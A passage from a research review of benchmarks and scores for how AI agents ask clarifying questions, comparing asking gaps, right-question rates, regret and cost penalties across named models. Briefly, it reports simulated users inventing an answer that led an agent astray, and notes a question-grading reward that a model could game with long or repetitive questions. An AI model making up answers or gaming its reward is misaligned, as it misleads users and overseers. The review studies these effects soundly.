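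On 17 of the larger tasks, even that preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task, more than on the smaller ones, but uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. These tasks involve many flights, vessels or clients, so an agent limited to 15 messages has to choose its questions carefully.

The loss of the first plan shows whether an agent learned enough, but not how close it came. A plan that ignores one deadline usually can't work and has a loss of 1, the same as a plan that ignores every hidden fact. GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore uncover half of what mattered and still have a loss of 0.60.

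Tang, Fan and colleagues call the loss of the first plan minus the loss with full information the asking gap. By this measure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.56) looks slightly better than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.57), although its first plans were much worse. Its gap is small partly because it also plans badly when it has all the facts.

After up to two revisions, the losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 although it had asked almost no questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended within 0.03 of one another. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often what, so it can repair a plan without having asked good questions. Tang, Fan and colleagues therefore judge asking by the first plan and report the final plan as a measure of recovery. If a manager replies "wrong months" to a finished sales report, the agent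 gets the answer it should have asked for, but the manager has already spent time reading a report they can't use.

### How people answered the agent

How much an agent recovers also depends on what the operator says when rejecting a plan. To study this, Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants were not experts in the tasks, so they received the hidden facts as notes, along with a check of each plan.

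After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies only rejected the plan or gave a hint, without stating the fact that would have corrected it. The default simulated user, which had the same notes and rules, left the fact out in 7% of such replies, which made revising easier for the agent than it would be with people.

First plans looked worse with the default simulated user than with people (48.5% were unworkable, compared with 32.9%), while final plans looked slightly better (6.1% compared with 7.6%). The easy corrections may explain the difference in final plans. Tang, Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference in first plans, but people revealed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24), which may have helped.

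They then used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, CalOp, which also played the operator in the main experiment. At each turn, a program chooses how to react, how many facts to reveal and how long the reply should be, using rates taken from the participants' replies. One call to a language model picks the facts that the agent asked about, and another writes the reply. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures of reply style and content, its average distance from the participants was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the default simulated user. This comparison probably overstates how realistic CalOp is, because about half of the human replies in it came from the people whose behaviour had set CalOp's rates.

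It is less clear whether CalOp leads agents to the same results as people do. On the 22 tasks, the final plans had an average loss of 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the default simulated user. The uncertainty intervals overlap. The main finding held with either simulated user. On the 24 smaller tasks, 16 of DeepSeek's first plans were unworkable with CalOp and 14 with the default, compared with one or two when the operator gave every fact at the start.

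### Requests that no solver can score

All of these scores need a precise goal, a rule for which plans are allowed and a known set of hidden facts. Even in Ask2Decide, the solver could not prove which plan was best on the two hardest tasks, so the regrets for those tasks are ranges. A twin's regret of 0 holds only for the two situations that Tang, Fan and colleagues checked, so a twin could still matter to an agent that knows some but not all of the other facts.

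Most requests have no such reference. No solver can calculate the loss from sending a sales report to the wrong team, so someone has to choose the 0.2. When Dong and colleagues built agents that choose questions by decision value, they set the stakes themselves, with a correct guess worth 1 in an animal game and 10 in a medical diagnosis. They also fixed the list of possible actions. The models estimated the probabilities, reasonably accurately for animals but less so for diagnoses. For an everyday request, the agent would have to estimate the stakes as well.

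Some conversations don't lead to a specific decision. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter. Decision value rightly ranks asking whether a candidate is willing to relocate above asking whether they prefer coffee or tea, although both answers can carry one bit of information. But it doesn't help when the recruiter is exploring a candidate's background and unexpectedly learns that they worked at NASA. That discovery is valuable because it suggests new questions, not because it settles a decision that anyone had specified.

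A model's opinion of what is worth knowing is a poor substitute for a solver. De Lima and Yang had 11 open models judge whether statements from a collection of debate arguments were worth pursuing for various purposes. Correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, so a score based on one model's opinion could change considerably if a different model were used. Judging questions about a concrete task may be easier than judging debate arguments, but an evaluator would have to check that.

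Users can sometimes supply what is missing, because ranking two questions takes much less information than filling in a full table of losses. In the sales example, if a manager says that getting the months wrong would be far worse than getting the team wrong, that is enough to rank the question about the quarter first.

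## Why can a sensible question still leave the result no better?

The decision value of a question assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent acts on it correctly. On that assumption, asking about the quarter for the sales report is worth 0.3. In practice, four things have to go right between the question and the finished work:

1. The question targets a gap that matters.
2. The user can answer it.
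3. The agent uses the answer.
4. The task moves forward as a result.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, only 41% of questions (0.8⁴) succeed at all four steps, and asking about the quarter is worth about 0.12. Such losses may partly explain why models that could ask questions in LHAW regained only some of the performance they had lost because of missing facts.

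A pass rate doesn't show which step failed. Suppose three agents all deliver a sales report for the wrong months. The first asked about the chart colour. The second asked which database table holds the fiscal calendar, which the manager doesn't know. The third asked whether the manager meant the calendar or fiscal quarter, was told fiscal, and started in January anyway. All three fail, although the third asked the right question. An evaluator who scored only the questions would rate the third agent highly, even though its report is as useless as the others.

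### Right questions and progress

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a benchmark that scores the first step separately from the later ones. Its 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, each require a chain of web searches, and the researchers planted one to three ambiguities along each chain, 463 in total. One question begins with an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, then moves to the publisher of an earlier game in the series. The original version named the award, which identified the game as *My Time at Sandrock*. The researchers changed the name to "an award", so *My Time at Portia* fits too. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher and carry on without any sign that it has gone wrong.

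If the agent asks a question that targets the ambiguity, a simulated user gives it a clue, such as the name of the award. Two scores describe the questions:

right-question rate = steps with a right question ÷ steps at which the agent asked

progress rate = steps with a right question that the agent then completed ÷ steps at which the agent asked

The last column of the table is the second divided by the first, which gives the share of right questions that led to progress. "Ambiguities detected" is an F1 score that also counts the ambiguities the agent reached without asking about them.

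| Model | Final answers correct | Ambiguities detected (F1) | Questions per task | Right-question rate | Progress rate | Right questions that led to progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 0.84 | 93.8% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.5% | 0.81 | 87.8% | 82.2% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 47.2% | 0.60 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
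| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 94.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and MiMo v2.5 Pro asked questions about equally often and were about equally likely to ask the right one. But after the reply to a right question, Claude made progress 96% of the time and MiMo only 82%. Scoring only the questions would not have shown this difference.

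Qwen3.6 Max scores best on its questions but gives the worst final answers. It asked about 15 questions across the benchmark, probably where the ambiguity was most obvious. Both rates exclude steps where an agent should have asked but didn't, so they need to be paired with a measure of those missed questions, just as precision needs recall.

The progress rate also can't show that the reply caused the progress, because an agent sometimes gets past an ambiguity by luck. To see how often, Tao and colleagues took 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached and sorted the attempts by what the agent did. On average, agents completed 93.4% of the steps when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed after three searches or fewer, and 51.9% when they guessed after more than three. Every model's completion rate was at least about 30 percentage points higher when it searched and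 then asked than when it guessed.

Repeated searching was therefore slightly worse than quick guessing, and this held for eight of the nine models. The difference was less than a point for MiMo and about ten points for Gemini. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user. This is plausible, but agents probably also search longer on harder steps, which would lower their success whether or not the searching helped. The safer conclusion is that extra searches did not replace a question when only the user had the deciding fact.

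More and better-aimed questions did not always lead to better answers. When the instructions warned agents about possible ambiguity, average detection rose from 45% to 65% across ten models, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and detected far more ambiguities, yet its share of correct answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Each answer depends on a chain of steps, so an agent can resolve one more ambiguity and still fail at the next step. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. On versions of the questions with no ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% correctly and MiniMax M2.7 only 43%, so even if MiniMax asked perfect questions, it would still be wrong more than half the time.

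### Questions the user can't answer

DiscoBench provides a clue for every planted ambiguity, so a well-aimed question always gets a useful reply. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test what happens when such a question may not get one. They made 518 vague queries by removing details from real queries on the Chinese search engine Baidu. For example, they reduced a query for the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI to one for the best universities for AI.

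The test works as follows:

1. The model under test sees the vague query and writes one, two or three questions.
2. A simulated user sees the full query and answers only what it states. If the query doesn't settle the question, the reply is "unknown".
3. Another model rewrites the vague query using only the questions and answers.
4. A search agent called WebDancer researches the rewritten query and writes an answer.

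The model that rewrites the query never sees the full version, so any detail it adds must come from a reply. Only the model that writes the questions changes between tests.

To score the final answer, Huang, Xu and colleagues had run WebDancer once on each full query and extracted the facts it found. Each fact has a weight from 1 to 3. A new answer earns full credit for a fact it states, half credit if it leaves out an important qualifier, and nothing otherwise:

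score = 100 × (sum of weight × credit) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose the three facts for a query have weights of 3, 2 and 1. An answer that covers the first fully, the second partly and the third not at all scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 67.

With one question, 60% to 70% of replies were "unknown", depending on the model. Questions that asked only about location failed most often, with 75% to 87% getting no usable reply. Most of the full queries did not mention a place. "Which city do you mean?" seems a natural response to a vague query, and 236 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 518 questions asked only about location.

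The simulated user can answer only from what the person typed, so "unknown" shows that the full query didn't depend on the answer. The two-thirds figure is therefore closer to a measure of relevance than of how many real users could answer. For example, someone who searches for a gym without naming a city still knows where they live.

Even so, every model improved on the score of 19.4 without questions. The table shows the number of usable replies per query and the final score for each of the five models.

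| Model | Usable replies, one question | Score | Usable replies, three questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 26.5 | 1.25 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.38 | 23.2 | 1.19 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.38 | 22.5 | 0.78 | 26.2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 23.5 | 0.85 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 25.9 | 0.80 | 27.1 |

Getting more usable replies doesn't always improve the score. With one question, Qwen3 got more usable replies than Gemini but gained only half as much over the score without questions. When GPT-5.2 went from one question to three, its usable replies more than tripled, but its score didn't improve. ERNIE had the highest score with three questions, although it got fewer usable replies than GPT-5.2.

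ERNIE may have had an advantage, because it also played the user, rewrote the queries and judged the answers. Huang, Xu and colleagues tried other judges for the runs with one question. GPT-5.2's questions still did better than ERNIE's, and both did better than asking no question. But the gain from GPT-5.2's question was 7.0 points with ERNIE as the judge, 2.1 with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gains.

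### Which missing facts are worth asking about

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used software bug reports to study what makes a reply valuable. They sorted the information in the reports into six kinds, such as the error produced, the behaviour the user expected and the steps to reproduce the problem. They then gave a coding agent 700 shortened reports, each with one to three kinds of information hidden. The agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

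The study divided this loss among the kinds of information using Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for sharing credit for a joint result. Suppose the agent gets the sales report right 20% of the time when it knows neither the quarter nor the team, 50% when it knows only the quarter, 30% when it knows only the team, and 80% when it knows both. Learning the quarter adds 30 percentage points if the agent learns it first and 50 if it already knows the team. The quarter's Shapley value is the average, 40 points. Learning the team adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 20% to 80%, whereas testing each fact alone would have accounted for only 40 of the 60 points.

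Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not have a result for every combination of facts on every report, so they trained three simple models to predict success from the kinds of information present. They then calculated Shapley values for the predictions and averaged their absolute values.

| Kind of information | Example | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message and where the code crashed | 34% |
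| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 11% |
| External references | Linked documentation | 7% |

Information about the error probably matters most because it points the agent to the faulty code. But the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The averages also don't show whether a kind of information raised or lowered the predicted success, only how much it changed the prediction.

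Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information users most often leave out is not what matters most, but their figures conflict. In their table, error information is missing from 65% of 112 vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the two figures are swapped in their text. If the table is right, the information users most often leave out is also the most important.

### Why more questions stopped helping

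The researchers also checked whether users could answer the questions, counting a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. "Share the stack trace", a request for the program's record of where it crashed, is usually answerable. A question about the order in which internal components run usually isn't, because the person reporting a bug sees what the program does but not how it works inside. Answerable questions tended to be requests for concrete, precise and small pieces of information that the user could look up or copy.

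When GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions, a smaller share of them were answerable and the success rate levelled off. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the extra questions add unhelpful information that may distract the agent. Alternatively, the models may have asked more questions about vaguer reports, which are harder to begin with. Fixing the number of questions for each report would separate these two explanations.

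They then trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to ask better questions. It earned a reward for questions that were specific to the report, that the report did not already answer, that the user could answer, and that concerned important kinds of information. The resulting model, CLARITI, only writes the questions, and the same coding agent as before does the work. The table shows the results on 250 reports. Two rows are for versions of the model trained without one part of the reward.

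| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report | Answerable | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B, before reward training | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% | 0.583 |
| Trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% | 0.613 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% | 0.576 |
| Trained without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% | 0.596 |
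| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 0.622 |
| Full report | 41.6% | – | – | – |

CLARITI's success rate was only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5's, a difference of three reports, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Its reported success rate was 88% of the rate with full reports. Missing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 points, of which CLARITI recovered 75% and GPT-5 69%.

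CLARITI may have needed fewer questions partly because of what it asked about. About 26% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. By the figures in the table, GPT-5 asked nearly two answerable questions per report and CLARITI about one, yet the agent did equally well with either, so GPT-5's additional answers apparently added little.

The questions' relevance and answerability scores are poor predictors of how much the questions improve the result. Before reward training, the model had a higher share of answerable questions than CLARITI, but its results were barely better than with no questions. The version trained without the answerability reward had the second-highest relevance score and did no better. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from this version that unanswerable questions do active harm. But its share of answerable questions was about the same as GPT-5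 nano's, whose questions helped much more, so the harm must come at least partly from something neither score measures.

### What the agent does with the answer

Agents also fail after a good reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on conversations about company finances, some of which contained ambiguous questions. The models almost never asked about the ambiguous questions before training, but afterwards Llama 3 8B asked about 68% of them and Qwen2.5 7B about 71%. When they asked, only 28% of Llama's final answers and 18% of Qwen's were correct.

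Su and Healey see answering after clarification as the main remaining problem, but some of the wrong answers in their figures come from badly aimed questions rather than from failures to use the clarification. When a model asks about the wrong thing, the simulated user replies "irrelevant", yet the decision to ask still counts as correct. A right-question rate like DiscoBench's would show how many wrong answers follow badly aimed questions.

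Li and colleagues tracked individual requirements in PersonaCUABench. On information-finding tasks, agents asked 33 times about a requirement the user had left out, and then met it in 10 cases (30%). When the instructions stated the same requirements from the start, agents met 61%. On tasks that involved taking an action on a website, they met 14 of 20 requirements after asking. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a fact from a reply can be harder to act on than the same fact in the instructions.

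The agents had the same trouble with things that users said without being asked. In 60% of the cases where an agent scored lower on a user's own wording than on the original instructions, it had acted on the requirements the user raised and still got at least one wrong. A question can't help with a requirement the agent already knows. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the users' own wordings fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, although it took about nine more steps per task.

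A reply can also make the result worse. In one task, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users made up an answer, either 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024. The agent followed their answers and failed all four attempts. When given the original instructions, it asked nothing and passed.

A clarifying question may make users check the result less carefully, and that check is the last chance to catch a mistake. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions from a language model spent less time reviewing its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more satisfied and felt better understood. Among these people, errors on points the model had asked about were more likely to remain uncorrected than errors on other points. A manager who has just told the agent to use the fiscal calendar may not check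 that the report starts in February. If the agent asks the right question but ignores the answer, the user may therefore be less likely to notice the mistake than if the agent had never asked.

### Finding the step that failed

Researchers can locate a failure by holding some steps fixed and letting the others vary. Huang, Xu and colleagues change only the model that writes the questions, as do Vijayvargiya and colleagues, so differences in the result come from the questions. In *EgoUseBench*, the first question on an ambiguous task gets the same prepared reply whatever its wording, so the result depends on whether the agent asks and what it does next. Gulati and colleagues send the missing fact without waiting for a question, which tests only what the agent does with the fact.

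Combining these designs on one task would show which step lowers an agent's success rate the most. Suppose an agent gets the sales report right in 40% of runs when nobody tells it which kind of quarter to use, in 45% when it can ask, and in 80% when the researchers send it the word "fiscal" at the point where it would have asked. The agent can use the fact but rarely gets it by asking, so the fault lies in its questions or the user's replies, and reading the transcripts would show which. Suppose instead that it succeeds in only 50% of runs when the researchers send the fact at that point, and in 90% when the instructions contain it from the start. Better questions at that point could then raise its success rate by at most five points, from 45% to 50%. The agent would need to ask earlier or get better at changing its work once it has an answer.

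## How can benefit and cost be put into one score?

Knowing which step failed helps a developer repair an agent, but it doesn't show which of two agents is better when one gets more reports right and the other bothers the user less. To compare them, researchers assign a value to the result and subtract a penalty for the trouble it took to get it.

They apply this to the whole conversation because scoring each question separately doesn't measure how well the conversation went overall. Asking which team should get the sales report is useful the first time but a nuisance the second. An agent that already knows the quarter and the team may keep asking questions that each sound reasonable, and an agent that starts work too early leaves no question to score. Ask-F1 captures some of these problems, but it doesn't measure whether the finished work is right.

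### How RegretBench scores a conversation

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced RegretBench, a set of 6,287 ambiguous general-knowledge questions and 377 product searches. They kept a question only if its wording shows that it could mean several things. For example, they kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several notable scientists share the name, but dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because one meaning is far more likely than the rest.

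The test works as follows:

1. Each problem has a list of possible meanings and of the distinctions that separate them. For a question about the actors in the film *Red Dust*, the meanings are the films with that title, and the distinction could be the year of release.
2. The test software picks one meaning as the user's hidden intention. All of them are equally likely.
3. The model sees only the request and asks whatever it likes in its own words. The software matches its question to one of the distinctions, or marks it unsupported if it fits none.
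4. A simulated user replies according to the hidden intention. An unsupported question brings no information.
5. The model answers when it is ready. After five questions, it has to commit to an answer.

The score for one conversation is

reward = success − token cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the answer fits the hidden intention and 0 otherwise. The model loses a fixed number of points for each token it writes. It also loses points for asking unsupported questions, for asking questions after the meaning is clear, and for failing to answer in time. An uncertain, off-topic or contradictory reply from the user also lowers the score, even if the model's question was good.

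Some problems are harder than others, so Ta and colleagues compare each model with a reference planner. This program uses the lists of meanings and distinctions to choose what to ask and when to stop, under the same prices and limit on questions.

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret ÷ (planner's reward − reward of the best immediate answer)

Suppose three films share a title. A model that answers at once is right a third of the time and earns about 0.33. If the planner earns 0.95 and a model that asks one question too many earns 0.80, that model's regret is 0.15 and its normalised regret is 0.15 ÷ (0.95 − 0.33) = 0.24. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering at once, and above 1 means it would have done better not to ask.

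In practice, plain regret adds little information to the reward. In 15 of the 16 rows of the main results, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner is nearly always right and incurs almost no penalty for asking. The penalty is probably so small because the planner picks questions from a list, while the models under test must write their own. Normalised regret is more useful because it shows whether asking was worthwhile at all.

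### Similar success, different rewards

The table gives results on the general-knowledge questions. The last two columns show the reward with no penalty for tokens and with twice the penalty.

| Model | Success | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Tokens free | Tokens at double price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.4 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.798 | 0.519 |
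| GPT-4.1 | 0.793 | 1.2 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.772 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no reasoning) | 0.754 | 1.2 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.727 | 0.521 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (no reasoning) | 0.799 | 1.4 | 0.178 | 0.054 | 0.567 | 0.746 | 0.389 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.1 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.658 | 0.219 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the intended meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1's reward was 0.658 and Llama's was 0.439. Llama wrote nearly twice as many tokens and incurred more than six times as much in penalties, and each difference explains about half of the gap. Llama's normalised regret was 0.97, so asking questions was barely better for it than answering immediately.

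The reward also separates models that score the same with easy users. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.565 with a cooperative simulated user. With a vague user, who leaves out details, Qwen scored 0.433 and Maverick 0.529. With a user who sometimes contradicts earlier replies, Qwen scored 0.400 and Maverick 0.490. Maverick still succeeded about 77% of the time, so it lost points almost entirely through longer conversations and penalties. Qwen's success rate fell from 71% to 67%, and it asked roughly twice as many questions. With the contradictory user, Qwen's normalised regret was 1.00.

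Ta and colleagues report that Maverick had the best balance of three models on product searches. But its normalised regret was 0.99, compared with 1.07 for Qwen and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast. By this measure, none of the three did clearly better than a model that recommends a product without asking.

### The price decides the ranking

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tie at about 0.658. Gemini finds the right meaning more often, but it writes more and is penalized more. With no penalty per token, Gemini would lead by 0.798 to 0.772. With twice the penalty, GPT-4.1 would lead by 0.545 to 0.519, and DeepSeek V4 Flash would also narrowly beat Gemini. The two models tie at almost exactly the penalty that Ta and colleagues chose, so any lower penalty would put Gemini first and any higher one would put GPT-4.1 first. This calculation keeps the conversations fixed, although a model told the penalty might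 ask more or fewer questions.

With the chosen penalties, a model can also score higher while being right less often. When Ta and colleagues added one example of a good conversation to Qwen 3.5 Flash's instructions, its success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.3%, but its reward rose from 0.566 to 0.571 because it wrote less and incurred fewer penalties. A user who needs the right answer would prefer the version without the example.

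The penalty is also based on the model's tokens rather than the user's time. K2Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time, but its reward was about −4.2. It asked three times as many questions as Gemini, and its token cost was 33 times as high. If many of those tokens were reasoning that the user never reads, the score greatly overstates the burden on the user. The score can also understate that burden, since a question like "What was last year's margin?" takes only a few tokens but might take a manager an hour to answer.

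### A simpler score

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, count questions instead of tokens. They study a household robot in a simulated home, which helps a simulated person through days of twelve hourly steps. At each step, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do, ask what help they need, or simply act. Their score, Clarification Utility, is

utility = correct steps ÷ (all steps + questions) = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

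If the robot asks nothing and helps correctly in six of the twelve steps, its utility is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. If it asks four questions and gets nine steps right, its utility is 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56. If it asks at every step and gets all twelve right, its utility is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50. Perfect help with a question at every step therefore scores the same as help that is wrong half the time but involves no questions. That may be fair if a mistake means bringing the wrong cup, but not if it means throwing away the wrong letters.

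Every question adds the same amount to the bottom of the fraction, whether it concerns the person's general intention or one small detail. He et al. acknowledge this and suggest giving questions different weights. The formula also sets a much higher standard for questions from a good robot than from a poor one, although answering takes the person just as long. One more question raises the utility only if it adds more correct steps than the current utility. At a utility of 0.2, it needs more than a 20% chance of turning a wrong step into a right one, and at 0.8 it needs more than an 80% chance.

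He and colleagues found that methods could rank differently on utility and accuracy. One method, which prompts the robot to reason about its own uncertainty, had strong utility on several later days but lower average accuracy than two methods that learn when to ask. Another method got high accuracy by asking more often than any other.

### One number or several?

Researchers can rank systems by a single score, and developers can train agents to raise it. An agent can't score well by asking about everything, because each question lowers the score, or by never asking, because it then fails tasks it could have done. Dividing the gain by the number of questions, by contrast, can reward asking too rarely. Researchers who use a single score must also state how much weight they give the user's attention, or at least build that weight into a formula.

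The argument against a combined score is that no single penalty per question suits everyone. A user who is watching the agent work may hardly mind a question that would annoy someone in a meeting. Ta and colleagues also note that extra confirmation may be preferable when mistakes are serious. Dong and colleagues compared several simple rules for when to ask in guessing games, and found that the best rule depended on the penalty. At 0.01 per question, the best rule was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At 0.05, it was to ask exactly five questions, and at 0.20 it was to ask none. Their own method, which weighs the penalty before each question, beat every simple rule at the three lowest penalties, but at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0.

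Zhang and colleagues report the quality of the work and the demand on the user separately, then calculate how many quality points a unit of demand would have to be worth for two options to be equally good. Their agents handled customer-service and shopping tasks, with quality scored from 0 to 100. Each question counts as 1 unit of demand, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. An AI judge rates the question's readability and value. A question rated 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

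The table shows four of the eight models when they could ask freely. The last column is the gain from asking divided by the cost. This ratio is the break-even price, above which the user would be better off if the agent asked nothing.

| Model | Quality without asking | Quality with asking | Cost per task (units) | Break-even price (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
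| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 |

Readers can use these figures with whatever weight they give to cost. GPT-6 Astra does the best work at the lowest cost, so it beats the other three at any weight. Grok 4.3 scores 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 but costs 3.46 units more, so GPT-5.4 is the better choice of the two for anyone who would give up more than about one point to avoid one unit of cost. A single score would have hidden how close that choice is.

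The same method can set a limit on questions. Across all eight models, allowing at most three questions per task cut the average cost from 4.42 to 2.84 units and the average quality from 49.4 to 46.6, so the limit improves the combined score if each unit of cost is weighted at more than about 1.8 points of quality. The best single limit for all the models would be no limit at a weight of 1 point, two questions at 2 or 3 points, and one question at 5 or 10 points. Zhang and colleagues did not include asking no questions in this comparison. At a weight of 10 points, that would do better on average, since even agents limited to one question gained only 5.8 points of quality per unit of cost.

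Researchers who report benefit and cost separately still have to decide what counts as a cost. The limit of three questions reduces cost by 36% when Zhang and colleagues leave out exchanges that the company's rules require, and by 17% when they count each of those as one unit too.

### Can data set the price?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their cost units match what people find tiring. Two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher cost in 75% of the answers that weren't ties. The judge's rating of whether the questions were worth asking predicted their choice almost as well on its own, at 74%. Reading effort and the number of words in the questions each predicted it only 57% of the time, which is weak support for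 measuring a conversation's cost by its length. The number of questions was not much better as a predictor. In the 60 pairs where it differed, annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring in 62.5% of answers.

This is good evidence that pointless questions tire people more than useful ones, but it doesn't show how large the penalties for them should be. The researchers set the two penalties before the study, and the annotators only picked the more tiring conversation in each pair, which can't show whether a wasted question should count as 1.5 units or 3. The researchers also chose only equal-count pairs that differed by at least half a unit, and the annotators read the conversations without answering any questions themselves. To combine quality and cost into one number, Zhang and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 3 points per unit, which they chose after seeing the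 results.

Researchers also chose the other penalties. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and say that measuring users' mental effort is an open problem. Wang and colleagues set separate penalties for several kinds of trouble, but they assume the values.

Their model also shows that a fixed cost per question may be wrong, even if carefully measured, because the right cost depends on which other agents are waiting for the same person. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of this delay by calculating the expected cost of two tasks that share a person and subtracting the cost of each task alone. They prove that no ranking of questions based on each task separately is always best. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on their estimates lowered total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

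These studies don't measure how much quality people would give up to avoid a question. LHAW's busy-executive test doesn't measure this because its user was simulated. Researchers could measure it by having people use two agents on similar tasks, one that asks more and one that makes more mistakes, and varying the difference in mistakes until people switch from one to the other. Repeating this with people who are supervising several agents would show how much more quality they would give up to avoid a question when they are busy.

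## Can simulated users and AI judges stand in for real people?

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from experiments with simulated users rather than real ones, and often rely on an AI judge as well. A good score is therefore direct evidence only that the agent works well with those models. Whether it would work as well with people depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like them and how closely the judge's verdicts match theirs.

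### Grading a question by how it reads

A judge that reads only the conversation can grade how sensible a question looks. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses such a judge to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to ask questions while booking restaurants, hotels and trains. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversation and the model's question, then scores the question 1 or 0. It is instructed to check that the question is relevant to the context, precise and clear, specific, logically connected to what came before, and constructive. If the model asks nothing, it gets a 0.

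By these criteria, all four questions about the sales report in the opening example would probably get a 1. For example, "Which colour would you like for the charts?" is relevant, clear and specific. The judge has no information showing that the user would accept either colour, or that the sales data are in the project folder. A model that correctly proceeds without asking gets a 0, so asking never scores worse than not asking. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't discourage unnecessary questions and that a model could learn to ask long or repetitive ones.

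That didn't happen in their test. The model's success rate with a simulated user rose from 26% to 46%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8. But the tasks in the training conversations could not succeed without a question, so a judge that never rewards going ahead without asking did little harm. It is also unclear how much the judge contributed, because another copy of the model reached 45.7% without a judge grading its questions. The researchers trained that copy on pairs of conversations, one that succeeded with a clarifying question and one that failed without it.

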